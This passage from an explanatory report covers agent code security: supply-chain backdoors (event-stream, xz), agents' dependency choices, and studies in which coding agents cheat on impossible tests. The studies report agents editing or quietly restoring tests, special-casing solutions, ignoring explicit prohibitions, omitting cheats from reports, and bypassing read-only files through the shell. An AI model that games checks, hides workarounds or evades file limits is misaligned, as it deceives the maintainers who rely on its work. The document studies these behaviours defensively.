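A reviewer of Copay's repository would have seen, at most, a few new entries in a lockfile. A reviewer of event-stream would have seen a new line in the manifest and a call to a package that did what it was supposed to do. Even reading flatmap-stream's public source would not have revealed the hidden code, which was only in the published package, in a minified (compressed) file of the kind people rarely read. The maintainer had also removed flatmap-stream from the newest version of event-stream, so its current source looked clean. Developers found the attack in November because the hidden code used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning.

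xz Utils is a set of compression tools, and its library is on almost every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan added compressed files to the tests/ folder and described them as test data. Reviewers had little reason to object, since a decompression program needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and nobody can read a compressed file in a list of changes.

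The other part of the attack was in the release archive, the package of source files from which Linux distributions build the software. Its build script had a line that was not in the repository, which extracted code from the test files during the build and inserted it into the library. On some systems, the server that handles remote logins loads this library, and the attacker could then use a secret key to run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Freund also noted that none of the tests in the first affected release used the new files.

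An owner who ranks folders by risk would probably put tests/ near the bottom, because its contents are not supposed to go into the product. The build script put test contents there anyway, and someone who read only the repository could not have known.

### Which dependencies agents choose

Agents also introduce vulnerable dependencies when nobody is attacking. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Moving to a safe version required a major upgrade, which may break existing code, more often for agents (36.8%) than for people (12.9%). Overall,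 agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

The comparison is loose because it didn't match tasks between people and agents. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes and agents' fewer than two, so the two groups were probably doing different work. People who set out to update old libraries will naturally fix more vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities people introduced, 23.3% were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

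It's unclear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 345 of 26,760 pull requests, or 1.3%. Those pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, three quarters of them with a version or range. The figures of Singla and colleagues, from the same collection of pull requests, imply about 24,000 additions by agents. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, and Twist and Zhang ignored lockfiles, but that may not explain the whole difference. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in just nine of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, which seems low for a language whose projects use so many packages, so their text-matching method may have missed some. If their total is roughly right, requiring approval for every new dependency would affect only about one pull request in 78.

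Newer models still often rely on remembered version numbers. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 tasks that needed a dependency but didn't mention one. Opus declared a version that excluded the latest release in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The rate varied with how the agents declared the dependency. Every run for GitHub Actions, which has no package manager command, declared an outdated version. No npm or PyPI run did, mostly because the agents used commands that look up the current version. The agents chose some old versions deliberately. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of a database library was 26.7.0 and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

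Agents can also install packages from untrusted sources. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested nine combinations of harness and model with harmful installation instructions in ordinary project documentation. The agents were good at spotting suspicious package names, but they almost always installed from untrusted registries. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security prompt, combined with a check of names, sources and versions before installation, closed most of the gap between what the models recognised when asked and what they caught while installing.

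### What the defences close

Protecting manifests and lockfiles by name, as GitHub's default list does for agents' pull requests, ensures that a person looks at dependency changes. With requirements.lock on the list, the payroll maintainer would have been asked about the new parsing library. The check works best at the merge, because a harness rule for the edit tool doesn't match package manager commands, which agents often used to declare dependencies in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. A protected lockfile fixes the version, but even at the merge, a reviewer can't tell from a new version number and hash whether that version is safe or whether limits have doubled.

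Pinning a package by hash makes the installation fail if someone later replaces the package in the registry or alters it in transit. But if the package was already harmful when the hash was recorded, the hash will still match. For example, Linux distributions that recorded the hash of the xz release archive with the backdoor were certain to get that version.

Pinning only the direct dependencies in a manifest can increase exposure to malicious updates. He et al. simulated a year of releases and found this effect for npm projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies. A pin on a direct dependency doesn't pin that package's own dependencies, and when requirements conflict, npm may install several versions of the same package. A lockfile fixes the versions of all dependencies until someone regenerates it. Pinning also delays security fixes, and *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats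 in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites evidence that version ranges reduce the number of outdated and vulnerable dependencies.

Sharma and colleagues try to prevent outdated dependencies with a hook that checks each declared dependency against the registry. If the declaration excludes the latest release or the package doesn't exist, the hook blocks the change and shows the agent what to correct. This brought 93% of Opus's outdated runs and 96% of DeepSeek's to the latest release. However, a malicious update first appears as the latest release. In March 2024, a rule like this for Linux libraries would have steered projects towards the xz backdoor. Some package managers now delay new releases instead. According to Robert, who took the dates from the npm registry, pnpm has held them back for 24 hours by default since April 2026. That helps against attacks that somebody notices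 within a day, but the harmful versions of flatmap-stream and xz were public for more than a month.

Disabling install scripts prevents a dependency from running code when it is installed. GitHub, which owns npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). pnpm turned off dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and npm did the same with version 12 in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the new version also does not fetch dependencies directly from Git repositories unless the user allows it. Such a dependency could previously make npm run an arbitrary program even when the user had disabled scripts.

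Developers can still approve packages that need their scripts. According to npm's documentation, package.json lists the approvals, and each applies by default only to the version the developer reviewed. An agent that is allowed to edit package.json or run npm's approval command can extend the list, so the owner should protect both. The change also doesn't affect a project's own scripts. The Vite installation used a version of pnpm that already blocked dependencies' scripts by default, but Vite's own postinstall script still ran. The change would not have stopped the event-stream or xz attacks either, because their harmful code ran during the build or in the finished program.

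Reproducible builds let people check whether the package they install matches the source they review. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets the same bytes. Rebuilding flatmap-stream from its public source would have produced a file without the hidden code, and the mismatch would have given people a reason to investigate. Rebuilding xz from its release archive, however, would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but release archives of this kind routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone was not suspicious.

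Reproducible builds also don't reveal a harmful change in the public source, or one made in good faith that has an unwanted effect. The payroll system's new parsing library could come from the right registry, match its hash, run no install script and be reproducible, and it would still read 010000 as ten thousand.

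## What do agents do when a file is closed to them?

In the restructurings described so far, the agent moved code because someone wanted it tidier, and the access rule did not affect where the code went. But a rule can also affect where an agent makes a change. An agent that may not edit a file can stop and ask, look for another way to edit it, or get the result it needs by changing a file it is allowed to edit. The last option complies with every path rule. Most of the evidence on how often agents choose it comes from experiments with faulty tests, in which an agent can edit the test, change the code to make the test pass, or report the fault.

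### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks with automated tests and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the payroll specification sets a clerk's limit at 500, the altered test might expect 501. Code can then pass the test only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to guess at the agent's motives.

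The "one-off" alteration makes a single expected value wrong. The "conflicting" alteration makes the tests expect two different results for the same input, so an ordinary function can't pass them all. Zhong and colleagues applied both to 103 puzzles that need only a single function and to 349 repairs in real projects with many files. A language model wrote the alterations. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the project's original fix or with the unrepaired code.

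The instructions told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Agents cheated far less on the one-off puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of them. They cheated more often on repairs that were easy in their original form, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

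Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of workaround. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and changed the solution in one of three ways:

- adding a special case for the input in the test
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the same input gives different results at different times
- returning a value that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with

On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of cheating in more than 14% of theirs. A rule protecting the tests would therefore have covered most of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but much less of it by GPT-5 and o3.

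### Read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three settings on the repair tasks to find out what closing the test files would do. With full access, the agent could read and change the tests. With read-only access, it could read them, but the scoring undid any changes to them. In the third setting, the agent couldn't see the tests.

Read-only access to the tests reduced cheating, especially by Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. Agents could still cheat by changing the solution to make the tests pass. They did about as well on the original, solvable tasks as they had with full access. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, since an agent can't fit its code to a value it doesn't know, but agents then did worse on the solvable tasks.

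The payroll owner's rule matches the read-only setting, because it restricts editing in auth/ but lets the agent read everything. A ban on reading would remove information an agent needs to work around the file, but also information it needs for honest work, since it can hardly write code that calls auth/policy.py without knowing the file's interface.

Hiding a file works only if the agent can't find its contents elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes agents that looked for existing answers to benchmark tasks instead of working them out. Some found the published fix, and one found a public page containing both the hidden tests and the reference solution.

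In some transcripts, the model gives the closed file as its reason for changing code elsewhere. In one from the version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted to a conference, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly noticed that a test contradicted itself. It then wrote, "Since we can't modify the tests according to instructions, I need to adjust" the program, and did so. In another, o3 reasoned that it could neither stop nor modify the test, so the code had to change. Both models had been told to stop in this situation, but they followed only the instruction not to modify the tests.

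These transcripts are selected examples, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its output. The drop in cheating by Opus 4.1 balances these examples, because it means many runs that would have edited a test didn't succeed by another route. So closing a file leads some runs to a workaround and others to fail or give up.

### Forbidding an edit or forbidding a behaviour

Closing one file may help little, as a comparison of instructions shows more clearly. Zhong and colleagues gave models the conflicting puzzles without any tools. The models saw the tests in their instructions but could submit only a function, so they could not edit the test file. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, all of which forbade modifying the tests.

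Under the two loosest sets of instructions, which gave no guidance about faulty tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks, entirely through the code they submitted. The strictest set told the model to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to write code just to pass the tests. This reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Describing the behaviour to avoid prevented much more cheating than an instruction about the file, which had almost no effect.

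Instructions had less effect on the repairs in real projects, where replacing strict instructions with looser ones raised cheating from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Opus 4.1. Letting agents flag a task for a person and end the run had a larger effect for some models. It reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Opus 4.1.

When a deny rule returns only an error, the agent has no approved next step. With an ask rule, the maintainer can approve the edit or explain why not, as long as somebody is there to answer. An owner who uses deny rules can do something similar by telling the agent what to do when it needs to edit a protected file, such as ending the task and describing the edit it would have made.

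Agents don't always obey explicit prohibitions. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gave four models a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios that varied in pressure and difficulty. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated even if the instructions explicitly forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

### Newer models and the solution file

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are more than a year old. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the single-function puzzles to three Claude 5.5 models, which had ordinary tools and could edit the test file. A log that the agents could not access recorded every tool call. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on one-off tasks, of which Sonnet passed 43%.

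All of these cheats were special cases in the solution, and none left an edited test behind. But the log shows that in three Sonnet runs, from this study and a later one, the agent changed the test, ran it, and immediately restored it, so a check at the merge would have missed those edits.

Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, used the same puzzles to test a harness that makes the model state a reason for each tool call. They ran two open-weight models and found 49 cheats in 400 completed runs. The agent tampered with the tests in 16 of these and tailored its solution to the tests in the other 33. The two models tended to cheat in opposite ways, as the table shows alongside Ghosh's results.

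| Model | Runs on impossible tasks | Cheats | Through the tests | Through the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 180 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 180 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 120 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The cheating rates are not directly comparable because the two studies used different harnesses and instructions. In both, the agents could have edited the tests, but in 79 of the 95 cheats they changed the solution instead. A path rule for the test file would have applied to at most the other 16. That count may be too high, because four of the 49 cheats found by Bobadilla and colleagues were on tasks whose test file was broken, and editing it may have been an honest repair.

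These results also show that an agent may work around a file without first trying to edit it and being refused. In Ghosh's study the agents could edit the test file, but they put their cheats in the solution anyway. Of the 55 cheats in the study's main experiments, which included runs with a warning about review, 16 had the special case in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test. Most of the others came soon after one or more failed test runs. A long series of failures didn't make cheating more likely. So in many of these runs the agent read the faulty test and wrote code to match it, rather than reacting to an obstacle as a frustrated person might.

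In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) look for cheating by checking for edits to the test file, running tests that the agent never sees, and having a language model judge the solution. They found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, while the hidden tests added little.

### What one sentence can change

Ghosh also tested whether adding one sentence to the instructions would reduce cheating by Sonnet 5.5, the model that cheated most. Ghosh ran the model on the same 60 one-off tasks with each version of the instructions.

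| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 solvable tasks with each sentence and 29 without any, so the sentences didn't measurably reduce its success on these tasks. With only 30 tasks, this result rules out a large loss but not a small one.

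The most effective sentence describes the forbidden behaviour and mentions no observer, which matches the comparison of instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. Ghosh's results can't show whether the other sentences worked because the model expected to be caught or because they made it more likely to consider what the user wanted.

A notice that the session is recorded could also move the cheating to a place that seems unobserved. To test this, Ghosh gave Sonnet the notice and a second command tool, falsely described as private. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the notice and 24 with neither. It wrote none of the four cheats through the supposedly private tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original rate but could easily have missed a smaller shift.

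Agents often admitted what they had done when asked. When the harness in Ghosh's main experiments requested a final report, the agents accurately admitted all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote almost no text for the user while working. Bobadilla and colleagues required the model to state its reasons as it worked, and it disclosed the cheating there in 44 of 49 cases.

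For the payroll owner, this suggests a simple addition to a path rule. At the end of each task, the harness can ask the agent what it changed, why, and whether any change replaced an edit it could not make. This would not be a security control, since it relies on the agent's own account, but it could alert a maintainer to a change in common/roles.py that no path rule would flag.

### From faulty tests to a protected folder

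The closest payroll equivalent of these experiments would be a task that the agent cannot finish without changing who may approve a payment. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to make a payment go through that is failing because auth/policy.py correctly rejects a suspended approver. The agent may not edit that file without approval. It could explain the problem, or change common/roles.py so that the approver no longer appears suspended. The second choice would make the payment test pass without changing auth/.

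None of these experiments measured how often an agent would make that second choice. *ImpossibleBench*, *Truthgate* and *EPISTEME* counted passes on faulty tests. The agents made their special cases in code that the task required them to edit, and nobody checked whether they would move a security decision into a helper to avoid a rule. Also, a model that readily fits a function to a wrong expected value may still refuse to let a suspended employee approve payments, because the harm is easier to recognise.

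The rates don't carry over to everyday work either. The researchers made every task impossible, so the agent could get a clear signal of success only by cheating. Most real tasks have an honest solution, which gives an agent less reason to look for a workaround. But a protected file can create the same situation within an ordinary task, when the task needs an edit that the agent isn't allowed to make.

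The closest observation to the payroll case is still the run by Lim and Neo described earlier, in which Kimi K3 left a read-only file untouched and put the new code in another file. That code was an ordinary feature, and the agent wasn't trying to conceal anything. The run shows that a closed file can determine where new behaviour goes, but a single run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

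Redirected changes may also be harder for a reviewer to recognise than a forbidden edit. Zhong and colleagues had language models read transcripts of successful cheats, and the models detected 86% to 89% of those on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% of those on the repairs in larger projects. In one repair, the agent described its change as preserving compatibility with older code, and the model checking it accepted the explanation. A path rule detects a forbidden edit without anyone judging such an explanation, but when the change is in a permitted file, someone has to understand the code.

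### Written rules and an enforced gate

The experiments with notices suggest that a well-chosen sentence can change an agent's behavior considerably. Many teams rely on such sentences in a rules file at the top of the repository, which the agent reads before starting work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the agent has read. This part of the study tested boundaries on web requests, not files. For example, one service refused the agent's request, and the documentation mentioned an older route that the agent was not supposed to use.

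Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked behind the gate in small repositories, with the vendors' permission prompts switched off. In 90 steps, half with the rules file and half without, an agent tried to cross a boundary only five times. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked every request.

The numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference. The most useful comparison is also missing, because a mistake in the experiment's script meant that agents with the rules file and agents with no file always ran with the gate. Dhuri can therefore report how often those agents tried to cross the gate, but not how often they would have succeeded without it. In a third group, which had a neutral file of similar length and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and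 the service itself refused three of them.

The file clearly affected ordinary programming, though not as intended. One line required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid executing it twice. Another required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex applied the first line to parts of the program where the task hadn't specified keys. Its average score on tests it could not see fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of the other three agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

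Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. A written rule can describe behaviour no matter which file the code is in, but each model has to interpret it. The sentence in Ghosh's experiment worked well with one model on one kind of task, so an owner can't assume a page of such sentences will work equally well with every agent.

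The gate avoided this problem because it compared each request with a fixed list. Dhuri points out that this is also its main limitation, since someone has to know every boundary in advance.

### What users report

Outside experiments, most of the evidence comes from people describing what went wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

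The team assigned each report one or more causes. Several of these concern agents that met a limit or went beyond one.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Shell commands fell outside the rules for the built-in file tools | 77 |
| A filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect | 52 |
| The agent took on more than the user had asked for | 50 |
| The agent ignored an instruction | 38 |
| An instruction dropped out of the model's input during a long session | 28 |

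The first row matches the gap described earlier between an agent's file tools and the programs it starts. In some of those reports, an agent could not read, change or delete a file with a built-in tool but could still do so through the shell. This workaround is cruder than changing a helper, because it changes the protected file itself or leaks its contents.

The last row matters for written rules because harnesses shorten the record of a long session to make room for new material, and this can remove an instruction. A more obedient model would not help, because it would no longer have the instruction to follow. A rule in the harness's settings stays in force however long the session lasts.

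These counts don't measure how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The collection also favours visible harm. In 83% of the reports that mention when the user noticed, the user noticed immediately, often because an agent had deleted or overwritten something. Zhong, Liao and colleagues also mention agents that changed test assertions instead of fixing the code, but such a workaround is easy to overlook when all the tests pass. If an agent was denied access to a file and changed a helper to get the same result, the user might never notice or report it.

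## Can a rule judge what a change does instead of where it is?

The payroll owner could replace the folder rule with a semantic one: "No change may let a user without the approver role approve a payment." The owner would no longer have to know which files matter, but a person or a tool would have to work out whether each change breaks the rule.

### Making the rule precise

Let D(R, u, p) be the decision that version R of the payroll system makes for a user with role text u and a payment p. Let A be the set of role texts that make someone an approver. A change that produces version R′ complies with the rule if

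D(R′, u, p) ≠ approve for every u outside A and every p.

The agent's change to the shared parser fails this test because it lets a suspended approver approve payments, and the text "approver (suspended)" is outside A. The formula contains no filename, so it doesn't matter that the edit was in common/roles.py. An edit to config/roles.yml that gave a limit to a role outside A would also fail.

If clerks may approve small payments, the rule needs an exception for them. The definition of A must also be independent of the code under review. If the owner had defined an approver as anyone the shared parser recognises as one, the agent's change would have added suspended approvers to A when it let them approve payments, and so would have complied with the rule.

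The rule also does not cover changes that affect only approvers, such as the library update that raised a limit from 4,096 to 10,000. To cover these, the owner could require D(R′, u, p) = D(R, u, p) for every u and p, so that no decision may change without approval. This stricter rule would also require approval for every intended change to the limits.

### Rice's theorem

No program can always decide correctly whether a change breaks a rule about what code computes. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

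The payroll rule shows why. For any program P, someone could write a version of the payroll system that runs P to the end and then lets a clerk approve a payment. If clerks are outside A, this version breaks the rule if P finishes and obeys it if P runs forever. A checker that was always right about the rule could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

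The theorem means that a checker for all programs must miss some violations, reject some harmless changes, or accept only code in a restricted form. A checker can still be right about one particular payroll system. The theorem also applies when the checker is a language model, because a language model is a program. The methods below differ mainly in which of these three limitations they have.

### Patterns and data flow

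The fastest method is to search the changed text for patterns and hold, for example, any change that contains "approve" or "limit". This takes a fraction of a second and catches direct edits to the obvious lines. But the agent's parser change only removes bracketed text from a string, which can be done without either word, so the search can miss it. The search would also hold a change that only adds a comment about a speed limit.

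Data-flow analysis follows values through the program instead. The owner marks where a value starts, such as the roles that the parser returns, and where it matters, such as the comparison with a payment limit. The tool then looks for a route between the two. If it finds one, the parser can affect payments, and the owner can have the tool hold changes to the parser. Like the program slices described earlier, a route shows only that a change could alter the decision, so the tool would also hold a harmless speed improvement.

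Some tools can't follow the payroll example that far. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested the scanner Semgrep in a setup that tracks such values only within one file, but the roles pass from common/roles.py to auth/policy.py. Limits in config/roles.yml aren't program code, so a tool may need a description of how the program loads them.

Tang and colleagues measured how well the tools' standard security rules distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. They collected 10,000 versions of C and C++ projects with a known vulnerability and 10,000 fixed versions. They ran Semgrep and several releases of two deeper analysers, CodeQL and Infer, and counted the findings in the files that each fix had changed. If a tool works, a vulnerable version should usually have more findings than a fixed one. In random pairs of one vulnerable and one fixed version, this was true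 between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, depending on the tool and release and counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

A code-scanning tool may warn about something unrelated to the flaw. In the network program HAProxy, one release of CodeQL gave the same overflow warning before and after a fix, because the fix did not change the line that triggered the warning. A result with no warnings can also mislead, because the tool may not have analysed all the code. In 79% of the Semgrep runs, the tool reported success but also logged a parsing problem or a timeout.

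A rule written for one payroll decision could do better than these general ones. Results were somewhat better in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which judged each sample of model-written code on a single type of flaw. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep found 54%, and 52% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct 39% of the time, because 39% of all samples were vulnerable.

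### Comparing behaviour before and after

A checker can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and report every difference in their decisions. Suppose the staff records contain 60 different role texts and the owner tries 20 payment amounts, including some just below and above each limit. Each version makes 1,200 decisions, which should take seconds. The report would show that the parser change lets a suspended approver's payment through when the old version refused it. A maintainer can see that this is wrong without reading the parser.

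A rule that judges what a change does works wherever the change is, even outside the repository. For example, if an agent edited only the lockfile, but the new parsing library it brought in caused an approver's payment of 5,000 to be approved instead of refused, the rule would catch the difference.

The comparison misses cases that the inputs leave out. If nobody is suspended this week, the staff records contain no such role text and the two versions give the same results. If the decision depends on the date, the results may also match today and differ next month. An agent that can read the list of inputs could fit its code to them, as some agents did with faulty tests.

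Judging actions by their effects also helps with shell commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a container without network access and records what it does. A model reads a short report of the effects and allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, the model blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of the twins. This is consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that no policy can distinguish two cases when its inputs are identical, since the report adds the information that was missing. Asking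 the model to predict the effects from the code prevented at least as much harm, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

Caper would show that the payroll test suite had rewritten auth/policy.py. But it doesn't check file edits, and the edit to common/roles.py does no harm until the payroll system runs. A tool could also behave well in the sandbox but differently the next time it runs.

### A model as reviewer

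A model can apply a rule written in ordinary language and follow a change into the rest of the repository. Following the change matters in the payroll example because the edited line is in common/roles.py but takes effect in auth/policy.py. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

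In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (October 2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 known vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They traced nearly every vulnerability to the change that introduced it. In most cases they confirmed this by running an input that triggered the flaw after the change, but not before it or after the repair. Each model received the change, its commit message and the repository, but no description of the flaw. A finding counted only if another model judged that it explained the real cause.

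| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Progress is fast, though. In the same harness, GPT-6 sol found all but four of the vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had found, plus 58 more.

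The models found 69.6% of the flaws that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more, and the gap remained among changes of similar size. They also found about half of the logic errors, compared with 73.1% of the memory errors. In one logic error, from the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime, a function began to expect a different kind of table number, but an unchanged caller elsewhere still supplied the old kind. The payroll change is also a logic error that depends on an unchanged file. However, a payroll system is far smaller than Firefox, so its flaws should be easier to trace.

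Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. They ran the models on repaired versions of the changes, but the judge credited only flaws that were still present, so reporting the removed flaw could not count against a model. On about three in four repaired versions, the model reported something in a file involved in the original flaw. Some of these findings may be real problems of another kind, but an owner who held every change with a finding in a sensitive file would have held most of the repaired versions too.

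In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. For example, four models described dangling memory in the download tool curl as a memory leak. Such a report may lead a maintainer to look for the wrong problem in that file.

The wording of a rule also affects the result. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) used a synthetic set of 2,643 tool calls to compare rules with and without examples of what they cover and what they don't. The examples improved detection for all 23 models available and reduced false alarms for 21. With one model, Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company in this field, and the study tested actions, not code changes. Still, the payroll owner could easily add examples to the rule, such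 as "reading role names more loosely counts, and renaming a variable doesn't".

Companies already merge code on a model's judgment. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that combines fixed exclusions, including path rules, with a risk score and a model reviewer. They added the model because fixed checks, including path checks, "cannot determine what a code change actually does". The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. Production incidents were one-fiftieth as common among the changes it reviewed as among others. But the system was built to handle low-risk changes, so this difference doesn't show that the model prevents incidents.

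Meta's model treats refactoring that preserves behaviour as safe. The payroll agent's first refactoring fits that description, even though it moved the role parser out of the protected folder. A semantic check would be right to allow it, provided the check also covers every later change to common/roles.py. Meta still requires a person to review code covered by SOX, a US law on financial reporting, before it merges.

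### What false alarms cost

Harmful changes are rare, so even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. If a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 8 harmful changes and about 50 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful changes | 8 | 2 |
| 990 harmless changes | about 50 | about 940 |

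Only about one in seven flagged changes is harmful. If the maintainer still reads carefully after a run of false alarms, they can find eight of the ten harmful changes by reading 58 changes instead of 1,000. Flagging only 1% of harmless changes would make nearly half of the flags correct. Raising detection from 80% to 90% would catch only one more harmful change.

This is why Trębacz and colleagues chose to let OpenAI's code reviewer miss more problems in return for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers bypass a noisy tool, which then protects nothing. An owner guarding payments might choose differently, since one missed change could do more harm than many wasted reviews. In an example Adams and colleagues give, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of a team's 1,000 changes would cause incidents, the score would flag 100 changes,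 including six of those 10.

A second reviewer helps less than expected because models tend to miss the same things. All eight models tested by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. If the models had made independent errors at their measured rates, together they would probably have found every vulnerability.

### Permission classifiers in current agents

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

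| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Unauthorised actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but increases misses. The 17% is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

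People did far worse in a later test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, only about 5% refused. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

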